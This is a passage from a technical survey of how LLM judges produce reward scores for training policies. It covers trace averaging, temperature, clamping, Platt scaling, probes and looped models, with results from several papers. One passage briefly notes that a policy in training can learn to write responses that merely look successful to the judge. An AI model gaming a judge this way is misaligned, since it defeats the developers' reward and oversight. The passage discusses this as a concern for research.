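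The compute needed for an extra trace depends on its length. In Lee and colleagues' summary comparisons, the prompt had about 830 tokens and the reasoning only 61. If the system processes the prompt once and reuses the result, 16 traces take about twice as many tokens as one. With reasoning of 2,000 tokens, they take almost 12 times as many. A pairwise judge also needs to see the pair in both orders, so Lee and colleagues ran every sample twice. A developer can instead sample half the traces with each order, which keeps the total at K.

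A best-of-n system chooses once, so it needs an accurate average score for each candidate. Reinforcement learning can use noisier scores because the noise partly cancels over many updates. If the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, one sampled trace per response gives the right update on average. A developer who can sample 32 traces could then score one response 32 times or 32 responses once each. Scoring 32 responses also averages out the variation between responses, but the policy has to generate more of them.

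Sampling more traces per response also makes identical rewards less common. If eight responses each have a marginal probability of 0.95, a single trace per response gives all eight the same reward in about 66% of groups. Four traces per response reduce this to about 19%. But when the marginal probabilities are equal, as they are here, the added differences in reward are all noise.

A response needs fewer traces if the judge nearly always reaches the same verdict on it, which saves some compute. *Best-of-∞* (2025) does something similar for answers to reasoning problems. It treats each vote as a sample from an underlying distribution of answers and stops sampling when a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the data, is decisive enough.

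But stopping once the majority verdict is clear can distort a graded reward. Suppose a program samples three traces, stops if they agree, and otherwise continues until it has a very accurate average. A response with a marginal probability of 0.7 gets three "Yes" verdicts in a row 34% of the time, and the program records a 1. The response's average recorded score is 0.78 instead of 0.7, so stopping early makes the reward look more certain than it should. Choosing the number of traces from a separate pilot run avoids this bias.

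### Results from other judges

Other judges have gained much less from repeated sampling, and one lost accuracy. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own principles for a request, critiques the responses against them and rates each response from 1 to 10. To combine several traces, the program adds up each response's ratings. With 32 traces, the total can take 289 values instead of 10.

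The table lists its results beside those of Lee and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues' GRAM-R². The accuracies come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The plainer judge in the last two rows is a baseline that Liu and colleagues built on the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM.

| Judge and test | One trace | Several sampled traces |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, summaries | 78.0% (greedy) | 72.8% to 76.2% with 16, depending on temperature |
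| GRAM-R² 8B, RM-Bench | 85.7% | 86.1% with 16 |
| GRAM-R² 3B, RM-Bench | 83.8% | 84.6% with 16 |
| GRAM-R² 8B, JudgeBench | 81.0% | 81.6% with 16 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, four benchmarks | 69.9% (greedy), 67.9% (sampled) | 70.6% with 8, 71.0% with 32 |
| Plainer judge, same four benchmarks | 67.8% (greedy), 67.0% (sampled) | 67.6% with 8 |
| Plainer judge, votes weighted by token probability | as above | 68.1% with 8 |

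The gain from sampling several traces depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that 32 traces raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by 3.1 points, but their baseline is a single trace sampled at a temperature of 0.5. That baseline scores 2 points lower than greedy decoding, so a developer who already uses greedy traces would gain only 1.1 points from generating 32 times as many traces. For the plainer judge, a vote over eight traces was slightly worse than one greedy trace. Weighting each vote by its token probability made it slightly better, which weakly suggests that the probabilities still held some information after the reasoning.

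Liu and colleagues improved accuracy more by discarding bad traces than by adding new ones. They trained a second, discriminative model to predict whether a trace's principles and critique had led to the right choice, then summed the ratings from only the better-scoring half. Accuracy rose to 72.0% with eight traces, compared with 71.0% from a plain sum over 32. The filter needs labelled data and another model, but the judge stays the same.

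### Temperature changes the average

Lee and colleagues' result looks like strong evidence against averaging. At each of four temperatures, they sampled 16 traces for every pair of summaries and averaged the resulting preference probabilities. Agreement with human choices fell steadily as the temperature rose:

| Traces and temperature | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| 1 trace, temperature 0 | 78.0% |
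| 16 traces, temperature 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 traces, temperature 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 traces, temperature 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 traces, temperature 1.0 | 72.8% |

The temperature is the likely cause. Using 4 traces instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points. The experiment has no result for one trace sampled at a temperature above 0. That setting might have scored even lower, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM.

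Lee and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature produces poorer reasoning. They found no common pattern in the traces, but one of their examples is consistent with this explanation. Two summaries described a dispute over sick kittens from an adoption agency, and only the first named the parasite. At temperature 0, the judge preferred the first summary. At temperature 1, it mistakenly credited the second with naming the parasite and preferred that one.

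Temperature also changes what the average estimates. In the earlier example of a judge whose traces begin with one of four words, the most likely word (0.4) always leads to "A" and the other three (0.2 each) to "B". At temperature 1, 40% of traces end in "A". At 0.5, the model squares the four probabilities and renormalises them, so the share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. At 0 it is 100%. Averaging more traces at a low temperature therefore gives a more precise estimate of the share at that temperature, but doesn't bring the result closer to the marginal probability at temperature 1.

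A low temperature suppresses careless traces along with some genuine disagreement, and a high one preserves both, so neither is always right. A developer can compare a few temperatures on labelled pairs, using the same number of traces for each.

### Mistakes that the traces share

Averaging removes errors that vary from one trace to the next, but not errors that all the traces share. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes this distinction in its analysis of judges and states that more calls don't reduce a judge's average bias. For example, a judge that overrates long answers in every trace will overrate them just as much in the mean of a thousand traces.

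This may explain why Zhang and colleagues gained more than the others. One trace may miss an arithmetic error by chance, and another may then catch it. When a judge compares two essays, however, the main source of error may be a consistent preference for one style, which affects every trace.

A majority vote can make shared errors worse. A vote over 15 traces is right 95% of the time on pairs where 70% of traces reach the right verdict, but 21% of the time on pairs where 40% do. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the vote raises accuracy only from 55% to 58%, because a large loss on one half offsets most of the large gain on the other. Bahuguna found that for small models, majority voting lowers accuracy on most hard science problems, though these models were answering questions, not judging responses.

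A judge seems to repeat many of its mistakes when it is rerun. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 judges on whether AI agents had completed their tasks, using 1,019 records of agents operating computers. Rerunning a judge on the same record at a temperature of 0.7 changed only 6–9% of its verdicts, although the best judge was wrong about 10% of the time and most were wrong more often. So for most records, extra traces would repeat the same verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

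Adding different judges helped little. A majority vote among the best three beat the best single judge by about 1 point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the records, but voting can't identify which one. Sun and colleagues argue that graded labels weighted by confidence would use the pool better than votes, but leave this for future work. For their own training data, they kept only the roughly 85% of judged records on which nearly all the strong judges agreed. This made the labels cleaner but removed the close cases where graded labels would have been most useful.

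### Accuracy is a poor test of an averaged reward

Averaging more traces may improve a reward even when accuracy barely rises, because pairwise accuracy misses changes in the average that don't cross 0.5, as it did with label smoothing. Going from 8 traces to 32 halves the standard error of a score, but if p is 0.9, the verdict was almost certain to be the same with 8. The extra traces help to tell 0.9 from 0.8, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n test comes closer to measuring it, since the judge has to rank several solutions to the same problem. None of the voting results in the table shows what happens to a policy trained on averaged scores.

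A program that needs a graded reward should use the average across traces rather than the majority verdict. With enough traces, a majority vote turns marginal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 both into 1, so the developer still gets a binary reward after sampling many traces.

The average approaches the judge's marginal probability, which can be overconfident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) measured confidence by the agreement between repeated runs of judges that reasoned before choosing between two responses. For most models, calibration error was lowest at about 10 runs, and the models tended to become overconfident as the number of runs grew. Ten runs is a reasonable starting point for calibration, but the earlier calculation shows that it is far too few to rank two responses with similar probabilities.

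Verdicts that allow a tie need more care. Suppose ten traces produce five votes for A and five for B, while all ten traces for another pair produce a tie. Counting a tie as half a win gives both pairs an average of 0.5, even though the judge's verdicts conflict on the first pair and agree on the second. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, show that majority voting and averaged probabilities are both inconsistent when ties are possible. They also point out that a majority vote gives the same result for a narrow split as for a strong consensus. They instead fit a model of three-way preferences to the whole pattern of votes.

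### Clamping

Clamping replaces any probability outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.6 and a probability of 0.03 becomes 0.4. Clamping needs only one trace, no labels and a single line of code.

The Anthropic researchers who reported the collapse in 2022 clamped the labels from their reasoning judge before training a separate reward model on them. Limits of 20% and 80% improved results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them further, so the team used the narrower range for its main experiments. Without clamping, the trained policies learned to give more extreme responses. The team judged this by reading the policies' output and gave no figure for the improvement. The final policy, trained on clamped labels from the reasoning judge, seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained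 on the direct judge's soft labels.

Clamping has such a strong effect because, as with RLAIF's soft labels, the reward model's target score gap is the log-odds of the label:

| Label | Score gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |

If the judge confidently prefers the worse response, an unclamped label of 0.99 pushes the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 in the wrong direction. The tighter clamp reduces that gap to 0.41. It shrinks the gap for correct labels by the same amount, so the reward model also learns less from an obvious difference.

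For a fully collapsed judge, clamping is equivalent to label smoothing. Every label becomes either 0.6 or 0.4, as it would with a smoothing share ε of 0.4, four times the 0.1 used for GRAM. A narrow win and an overwhelming one get the same label, so the label records only which response the judge preferred.

A reward model can recover some gradation by learning from many similar pairs. Suppose one type of response wins 95% of the judge's verdicts and another wins 55%. After clamping, their average labels are 0.59 and 0.51, and a reward model that can't distinguish pairs within each type learns score gaps of 0.36 and 0.04. The type that wins more often still has the larger gap, but without clamping the gaps would have been 2.77 and 0.20. A reward model that memorises individual pairs doesn't recover this gradation.

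The smaller gaps may have helped the Anthropic policies for another reason. Their reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans. Clamping only the harmlessness labels makes harmlessness count for less in the combined score and shrinks the reward relative to any fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. Either effect could make a policy less extreme even if the judge's confidence had been justified, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

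Clamping does much less when the judge's output is the reward itself. If every reading in a GRPO group is 0 or 1, clamping changes the 0s to 0.4 and the 1s to 0.6. If the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, each becomes a fifth as large, which is much like lowering the learning rate. If they are divided by it, they don't change, because the standard deviation also shrinks to a fifth. For example, one "Yes" in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65 with or without the clamp. Copying the Anthropic remedy into direct reinforcement learning may therefore have no effect.

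### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Clamping uses the same limits whatever the judge's accuracy. A developer with labelled examples can fit the correction to them instead. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) notes that language-model judges are often overconfident. This overconfidence has prompted a growing number of methods for calibrating a single judge. The two simplest adjust the log-odds.

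Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, T:

p′ = σ(log(p/(1−p)) / T)

Platt scaling uses a slope a and an offset b:

p′ = σ(a × log(p/(1−p)) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. In both methods, the developer collects the judge's log-odds for a few hundred labelled cases, then chooses the parameters that make the labels most likely. With 400 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is 2 percentage points, which is precise enough for a correction with one or two parameters. (*Calibrated decision reward*, a method for reading the score without written reasoning, also includes Platt scaling.)

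The T here is separate from the temperature used to sample the trace. Raising the sampling temperature changes what the judge writes, while temperature scaling changes only the number that the program reads at the end.

If a judge typically gives its chosen verdict a probability of 0.9999 and is right 80% of the time, the log-odds are 9.21 for the stated probability and 1.39 for the accuracy. Dividing the stated log-odds by a T of about 6.6 makes them match the accuracy.

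| Probability before scaling | Log-odds | Probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.99999 | 11.5 | 0.85 |

The corrected probabilities look like a graded reward again, but they are one only if the judge is right more often at 0.99999 than at 0.999. Otherwise, scaling only amplifies the noise. The program also has to compute the log-odds from the logits, because no value of T can correct a probability that has already rounded to 1.

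Unlike temperature scaling, the offset b can correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict. Sun and colleagues found that their judges accepted failed tasks about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash accepted 96.6% of the successes and rejected 79.8% of the failures. Since 43% of the records were successes, about 78% of the records it accepted were successes, compared with 3% of those it rejected. The best correction based on the verdicts alone would therefore replace 1 with 0.78 and 0 with 0.03. These scores are much better calibrated, but every accepted record still gets the same one.

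### Why recalibration doesn't improve the ranking

Temperature scaling is a strictly increasing function, as is Platt scaling when a is positive. Both therefore keep responses in the same order and leave tied scores tied. Best-of-n picks the same response, and AUROC doesn't change, even if calibration error falls to almost zero.

The exception is a negative slope *a*, which reverses the whole ranking. Platt scaling can produce one if the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong, as did the judges that Qi and colleagues tested. The reversal may be right for the labelled sample, but it is a risky basis for a reward because the relationship between confidence and correctness could easily change on a new policy's responses. An AUROC below 0.5 is better treated as a reason to stop using the judge's confidence.

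In reinforcement learning, a correction that keeps the order of the rewards can still change the updates, because it changes the distances between rewards. If a group contains only two different rewards and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the updates stay the same, for the same reason as with clamping.

Recalibration can also change a ranking if the program combines several probabilities afterwards. Suppose two traces give response X readings of 0.99 and 0.50, and both give response Y 0.80. The averages are 0.745 for X and 0.80 for Y, so Y ranks higher. If the program first applies a T of 3 to each reading, the averages become 0.66 and 0.61, and X ranks higher. To estimate the judge's marginal probability, the program should average the raw readings and then recalibrate the result. For a fully collapsed judge, the order of these steps doesn't affect the ranking, because the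 readings take only two values and recalibration replaces them with two others.

When a program combines a judge's outputs, poorly scaled probabilities can give worse results than plain verdicts. *Who can we trust?* ranked machine-written summaries by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to each judge's pairwise comparisons. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 before fitting often worked at least as well as keeping them. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the correlation with human rankings was 0.36 after rounding and 0.33 with the probabilities. The paper takes the gap as a sign that the judges' probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Before using graded scores, a developer should check that they work better than the plain verdicts.

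Any correction also depends on the data it was fitted to. Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes a harder subset of 284 records, mostly cases on which the human annotators disagreed, and 30% of these records were successes. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 86.0% of the successes in this subset and caught 44.4% of the failures, so its "success" verdicts were right about 40% of the time. The correction fitted to the full benchmark would assign those verdicts 0.78. A policy in training can cause a similar shift by learning to write responses that look successful to the judge. The developer therefore has to refit the correction as the policy changes, using labeled responses from the current policy.

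## Reading the score without written reasoning

When the judge's written reasoning reaches a conclusion, it pushes the verdict's probability to 0 or 1, so a developer can instead read the probability before the judge writes anything. This usually keeps the score more graded, but the judge misses whatever it would have found by working through the response.

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen3 8B judge to name the better of two responses either with its first token or after a written analysis. Their results therefore show what is lost by skipping the reasoning. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct.

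| Test questions | First token | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% |

When the judge skipped the reasoning, it did little more than a point worse on chat and safety, but 11 to 19 points worse on code, mathematics and reasoning problems. It did no worse on knowledge questions, probably because analysis can't supply a missing fact.

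This pattern favours reading the score without written reasoning for open-ended responses, where the reward needs gradations and the judge loses little accuracy by skipping the reasoning. A reasoned verdict is better for mathematics, where a 0/1 reward can be enough.

### What the verdict token leaves out

A judge's verdict probability can still be close to 0 or 1 when the judge skips written reasoning. In *Auditing the Judge*, three open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The researchers read the probability of "YES" at the end of the prompt, so the judge wrote no reasoning of its own, although the prompt contained the full worked solution. Most of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

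The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. They ranked the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, by how well each separated correct from incorrect answers in the training data. They then trained a small neural network on the outputs of the best 32 heads at the position where the verdict belongs. The table compares how well three readouts rank correct answers above wrong ones. MATH is a set of competition problems.

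| Judge and problems | Probabilities within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | AUROC, written verdict | AUROC, probability of "YES" | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 96% | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 96% | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 75% | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 95% | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 89% | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
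| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 68% | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

A histogram of these probabilities would look much like a collapsed judge's. But they ranked answers far better than the written verdicts did, so the small differences near 0 and 1 were informative. The newer judges that Qi and colleagues tested gave similarly extreme probabilities, but those ranked answers worse than chance. A developer needs some labelled responses to tell these cases apart.

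The probe did better than the probability in five of the six tests. Its advantage was clearest among the answers most likely to be wrong. If a person reviewed the 66 of Gemma 3's 1,319 GSM8K answers ranked most likely to be wrong, they would find 39 of the 80 errors using the probe's ranking and 21 using the probability's. The judge's internal state therefore contains information about correctness that the verdict token leaves out.

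A probe is still a risky reward. When the researchers trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six cases, and in five it did worse than the probability of "YES", which needs no training. On MATH, the AUROC of Llama's probe fell from 0.865 to 0.595. Numerical precision and the limit on answer length changed along with the problems, so the cause is uncertain, but a policy also steadily shifts the data as it trains. The probe also needs thousands of labelled answers, and its scores aren't calibrated probabilities.

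Nobody in this study trained a policy on the probe's scores. Each problem also contributed only one answer, so the AUROC partly reflects which problems were hard, whereas GRPO needs a ranking of several answers to the same problem.

### A readout trained to give probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy on a score that the judge gives without writing anything. The score comes from a readout built by FuturixAI, the company where they work. The readout turns a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model into one that takes a question with a list of named options and returns a probability for each option, computed from the last hidden state in a single pass.

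For each response, the program asks "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders. It averages the two probabilities of "correct" to get p, then applies Platt scaling:

r = σ(1.036 × log(p/(1−p)) − 0.556)

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed during training. The judge never sees the reference answer.

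The most useful control is a judge with the same backbone, prompt, averaging and calibration procedure as the new readout. It differs only in reading the ordinary token probabilities of the option letters. Its fitted slope is 0.718 and its offset is −0.799, so the correction shrinks its scores more than the new readout's. A raw probability of 0.9 becomes 0.69 for this judge and 0.85 for the new readout.

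The policy, Qwen3 1.7B, trained for 100 steps of GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Only the reward changed between runs. The test, MATH500, has 500 competition problems, and each policy answered every problem four times.

| Reward | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once in four tries | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 |
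| Ordinary token probabilities | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 |
| New readout | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 |

Both judges improved the policy, and the new readout matched the answer key to within the noise. Random rewards had no clear effect, which matters because other researchers had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with meaningless rewards.

The 1.3-point gap between the two judges is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, and each reward had only one training run. Halfway through training, the policy rewarded with ordinary token probabilities was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. When Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one checkpoint twice, the scores differed by almost a point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a direct probability can train a policy, but only weak evidence that a developer needs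 the new readout to do it.

The two judges differed more clearly in the quality of their scores. On the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the new readout had an expected calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for ordinary token probabilities. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.956 and 0.943. When a group of eight contained exactly one correct answer, the new readout ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge did so 52.3% of the time.

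Better calibration helps group-relative training only when it changes the spacing or order of scores within a group. A judge that scores every response in a group 0.1 too low produces the same advantages as one with no error, because the group's mean also falls by 0.1. In 57% of the groups, the policy's eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so neither judge gave a useful signal about correctness.

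This reward reflects the probability the judge assigns to an answer being correct, not how good the answer is, so the MATH500 result doesn't show that the readout could rank good responses to an open-ended request. On RM-Bench, the readout chose the better response 89.1% of the time, while an 8-billion-parameter discriminative reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs reached 95.1%.

### Hard problems and partial credit

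The new readout's calibration got worse when the policy trained only on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 problems that the base model solved in at most three of eight attempts. On the policy's answers to these, the readout's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The Platt parameters were fitted on a set with a more ordinary mix of difficulty and didn't carry over to the hard problems.

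For this experiment they added a reward that does grade wrong answers. The program splits a solution into n steps and asks the judge which step contains the first error. If q(k) is the probability that it is step k and q(none) the probability that there is no error, the solution's progress is the expected share of steps before the first error:

progress = q(none) + Σ q(k) × (k − 1)/n

With r as the probability that the final answer is correct, the combined reward is

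r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

For a four-step solution with r = 0.2, the judge might assign probability 0.1 to no error, 0.2 to a first error at step 2 and 0.7 to a first error at step 4. The solution's progress is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, and its reward is 0.47. A solution that went wrong at the first step would get only 0.2. GRPO can learn from such differences in reward even if all eight answers are wrong.

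To check whether the steps the judge flagged were errors, the researchers took 800 failed solutions and had the base policy finish each one from just before the flagged step and from just after it. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%.

After 50 training steps on the hard problems, the combined reward raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 74.1%. Training with the answer key alone raised it to 75.3%. A third policy, which got a reward of 1 for answers that matched the key and half the progress score for the rest, reached 75.7%. Only the gains over the base model are statistically clear. The combined reward probably lagged because it separated correct answers from wrong ones weakly, with averages of 0.73 and 0.41. Recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers might help, but the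 researchers haven't tested it.

Code shows more directly what a judge misses when it can't work through an answer. Of the programs to which the readout gave a probability above 0.9, only 74% were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge that reads code without running it can't see an edge case that fails a hidden test. They haven't trained a policy with a judge that reasons first, so their results don't measure what is lost by skipping the reasoning. A 27-billion-parameter judge can probably check much of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's work in one pass, so a policy closer to the judge's ability would be a harder test.

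The approach takes fairly little compute. Scoring 256 answers in both option orders took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step. The researchers estimate that a judge that samples 8 to 32 written critiques per answer would have to generate ten to a hundred times as much text.

Fitting a new output layer to an unmodified model gives about half the improvement of fitting one to the converted model. On a benchmark of answers with known correctness, ordinary token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.217. A new layer on the original model's hidden states lowered it to 0.198, and a new layer on the converted model's hidden states lowered it to 0.177. The rest of the improvement comes from changes inside the model.

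### More computation without more text

A single pass through a model's layers limits how many dependent steps a judge can carry out. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) raises this limit by running the same layers several times. The output of the 24 layers goes back in as input, and the program can read the probability of each option after every loop. The judge writes nothing between loops, so it has no stated conclusion to copy into its verdict.

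SanSi is built on Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained to loop four times. Gan and colleagues trained small add-on weights with eight loops. The loss they used is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and applying it after every loop makes the early loops usable too. They then tested SanSi on 10,027 multiple-choice decisions and used it as the only reward for another model.

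| Loops | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error | Trained policy's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 0.105 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 0.75 | 0.088 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 0.79 | 0.085 | 51.1% |
| 8 | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.093 | 52.1% |

The policy in the last column, SmolLM2 1.7B, learned to answer questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It answered 37.0% correctly before training. For each question, the program collected the distinct answers the policy had sampled and listed them as SanSi's options. The reward for an answer was the probability SanSi assigned to its option, and the program never used the correct answer.

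Whether the reward improved accuracy depended on the quality of the judge. A reward read after one loop, which is a single pass through a small model, left the share of correct answers unchanged and made the answers twice as long. Early in training, that reward separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.90 after eight loops.

This reward compares answers with each other, because the probabilities of the options add up to 1. If every sampled answer is wrong, one of them can still earn a high reward unless the list includes an option such as "none of these". The method also relies on short answers that many samples share. Eight essays would be eight different options, and judging them would require a long prompt.

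Looping produces a mild form of the overconfidence that written reasoning causes. After the fourth loop, 90% of answers no longer change, but confidence keeps rising, including on wrong answers. Calibration was best after three loops, with an error of 0.082. Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops cut the error to 0.044 and kept accuracy at 71.8%. This resembles averaging over reasoning traces but needs no extra computation, because the program has already run every loop.

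The best evidence that silent computation can replace some written steps comes from puzzles in which each person says whether another is lying. SanSi was trained on chains of up to 8 statements. On chains of 9 to 16, it scored 49.9%, which is chance, after one loop and 72.6% after eight loops. Qwen3.5 4B, a larger model with the same training, scored 50.0% in its single pass.

For ordinary decisions, a larger model is a better choice than looping. Qwen3.5 4B scored 73.8% on the main test and used less than a third of the computing time that SanSi needed for eight loops. Looping is also hard to add to an existing judge. When Gan and colleagues gave the same training to a looped version of SmolLM2, which hadn't been pretrained with loops, it gained nothing. The main comparisons are with single-pass models, so they don't show how much of the benefit of written reasoning the loops recover.

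### A reward that keeps the judge's doubt

Gan and colleagues also trained SanSi itself by reinforcement learning. They gave it 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the probability it had stated for the verdict it sampled. They used this instead of the plain 0/1 reward, which pushes a judge's probabilities to the extremes.

Suppose "A" is right with probability c and the judge states a probability of p for it. Holding that stated value fixed, a judge that samples "A" with probability q earns on average

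q(c − p) + (1 − q)(p − c) = (2q − 1)(c − p)

The judge gets a higher reward by choosing "A" more often when p is below c, and less often when p is above c. When p equals c, the reward no longer favors a change in either direction. After eight loops, SanSi's calibration error was 0.076 with this reward and 0.093 with the original loss, while its accuracy changed by only 0.3 points.

The method works only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With two options, the advantages after division depend only on which option earned more and how many samples chose each. The size of the judge's error no longer affects them, so training doesn't push the judge to state the right probability.

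### Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain

Wu and colleagues try to get the benefits of both approaches by letting the judge answer directly when it is confident and reason when it isn't. They train it in two stages, starting from about 20,000 preference pairs. In the first, the judge learns to put its probability on "A" or "B" as the first token. In the second, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason, and GRPO uses a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

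The first stage also improved the reasoning. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter judge lost 4.8 points on RM-Bench after reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter version fell from 69.4% to 55.1% on JudgeBench, often because it never reached a clear verdict.

The loss in the first stage has an odd consequence for anyone who wants a graded reward. As printed, it is

L = −log σ(P(correct label) − P(wrong label))

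This is the Bradley-Terry loss with probabilities in place of scores. If annotators prefer "A" a fraction c of the time, the loss is lowest when P("A") − P("B") equals log(c/(1−c)). For c = 0.7, the difference is 0.85, so P("A") is 0.92 instead of 0.70. Above c = 0.73, the best value of P("A") is 1. A judge that fully minimised this loss would be overconfident even before reasoning, so its first-token probabilities need recalibration before they are used as rewards.

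At test time, the judge reasons only if two measures of confidence are both below their thresholds. One is the gap between P("A") and P("B"). The other falls when the judge assigns more probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. Wu and colleagues set each threshold to the measure's average over the training pairs that the judge got right. For the larger judge, the threshold for the gap was 0.642, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 for the preferred response.

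| Mode, 8-billion-parameter judge | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First token only | 77.6% |
| Always reasons | 84.2% |
| Reasons when uncertain | 84.3% |

The mixed mode used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning on every comparison. It answered 39% of the 14,632 test comparisons directly and got 96% of those right. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the 214 direct answers that were wrong. *CAMEL* (2026) uses a similar design and measures confidence by the gap in log-probability between the verdict tokens. It reports 82.9% average accuracy on three benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

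Both figures are accuracy results, and neither shows what happens when a policy trains on the scores. After slow thinking, Wu and colleagues' judge writes "A" or "B", and the paper defines no graded reward for that case. A developer could read the probability of the final letter, but that probability has probably collapsed, because the letter follows a written trace and the second training stage rewarded only correct verdicts.

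Using the two kinds of score together would distort the ranking. Suppose the judge's first-token probability that response W beats the reference is 0.90, and W keeps that as its reward. For response X the probability is 0.70, so the judge reasons, decides that X wins and gives it 0.999. X then gets a higher reward than W, although W was the clearer winner. The judge reasons mainly about close comparisons, where the probabilities are most informative, and replaces those probabilities with near-certain verdicts.

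Scoring every response to a prompt in the same mode would avoid this, but most of the savings would disappear. In these tests the judge reasoned first in 61% of comparisons. If that rate applied independently to each of eight responses, all eight would get a direct answer in about 1 group in 1,900. The real share would be higher because responses to the same prompt tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge, but in many groups one or two close calls would still require reasoning for all eight.

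## Replacing the token probability with a score layer, written scores or comparisons

A developer who wants the judge to reason about every response can take the reward from a source other than the verdict token. A numerical layer can score the response using the judge's critique, or the judge can write a rating as text. The developer can also combine many 0/1 comparisons into a ranking, or train the policy on the comparisons directly.

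### A score layer that reads the critique

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) adds the output layer of a discriminative reward model to a judge that can still generate text. For a request x and a response y, the judge samples a critique c, and the new layer computes a score r(x, y, c) from all three. Training takes three steps.

1. Fine-tune the judge on critiques written by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
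2. Replace those critiques with ones that the fine-tuned judge samples itself.
3. Train the layer and the judge together on the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a weighted loss for writing critiques:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) + λ × (critique loss)

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one, each with its own critique. Skipping the second step and training the layer on the larger model's critiques instead lowered the win rate in best-of-16 sampling by 3.3 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one, probably because the layer had never seen the kind of critique it would read in use.

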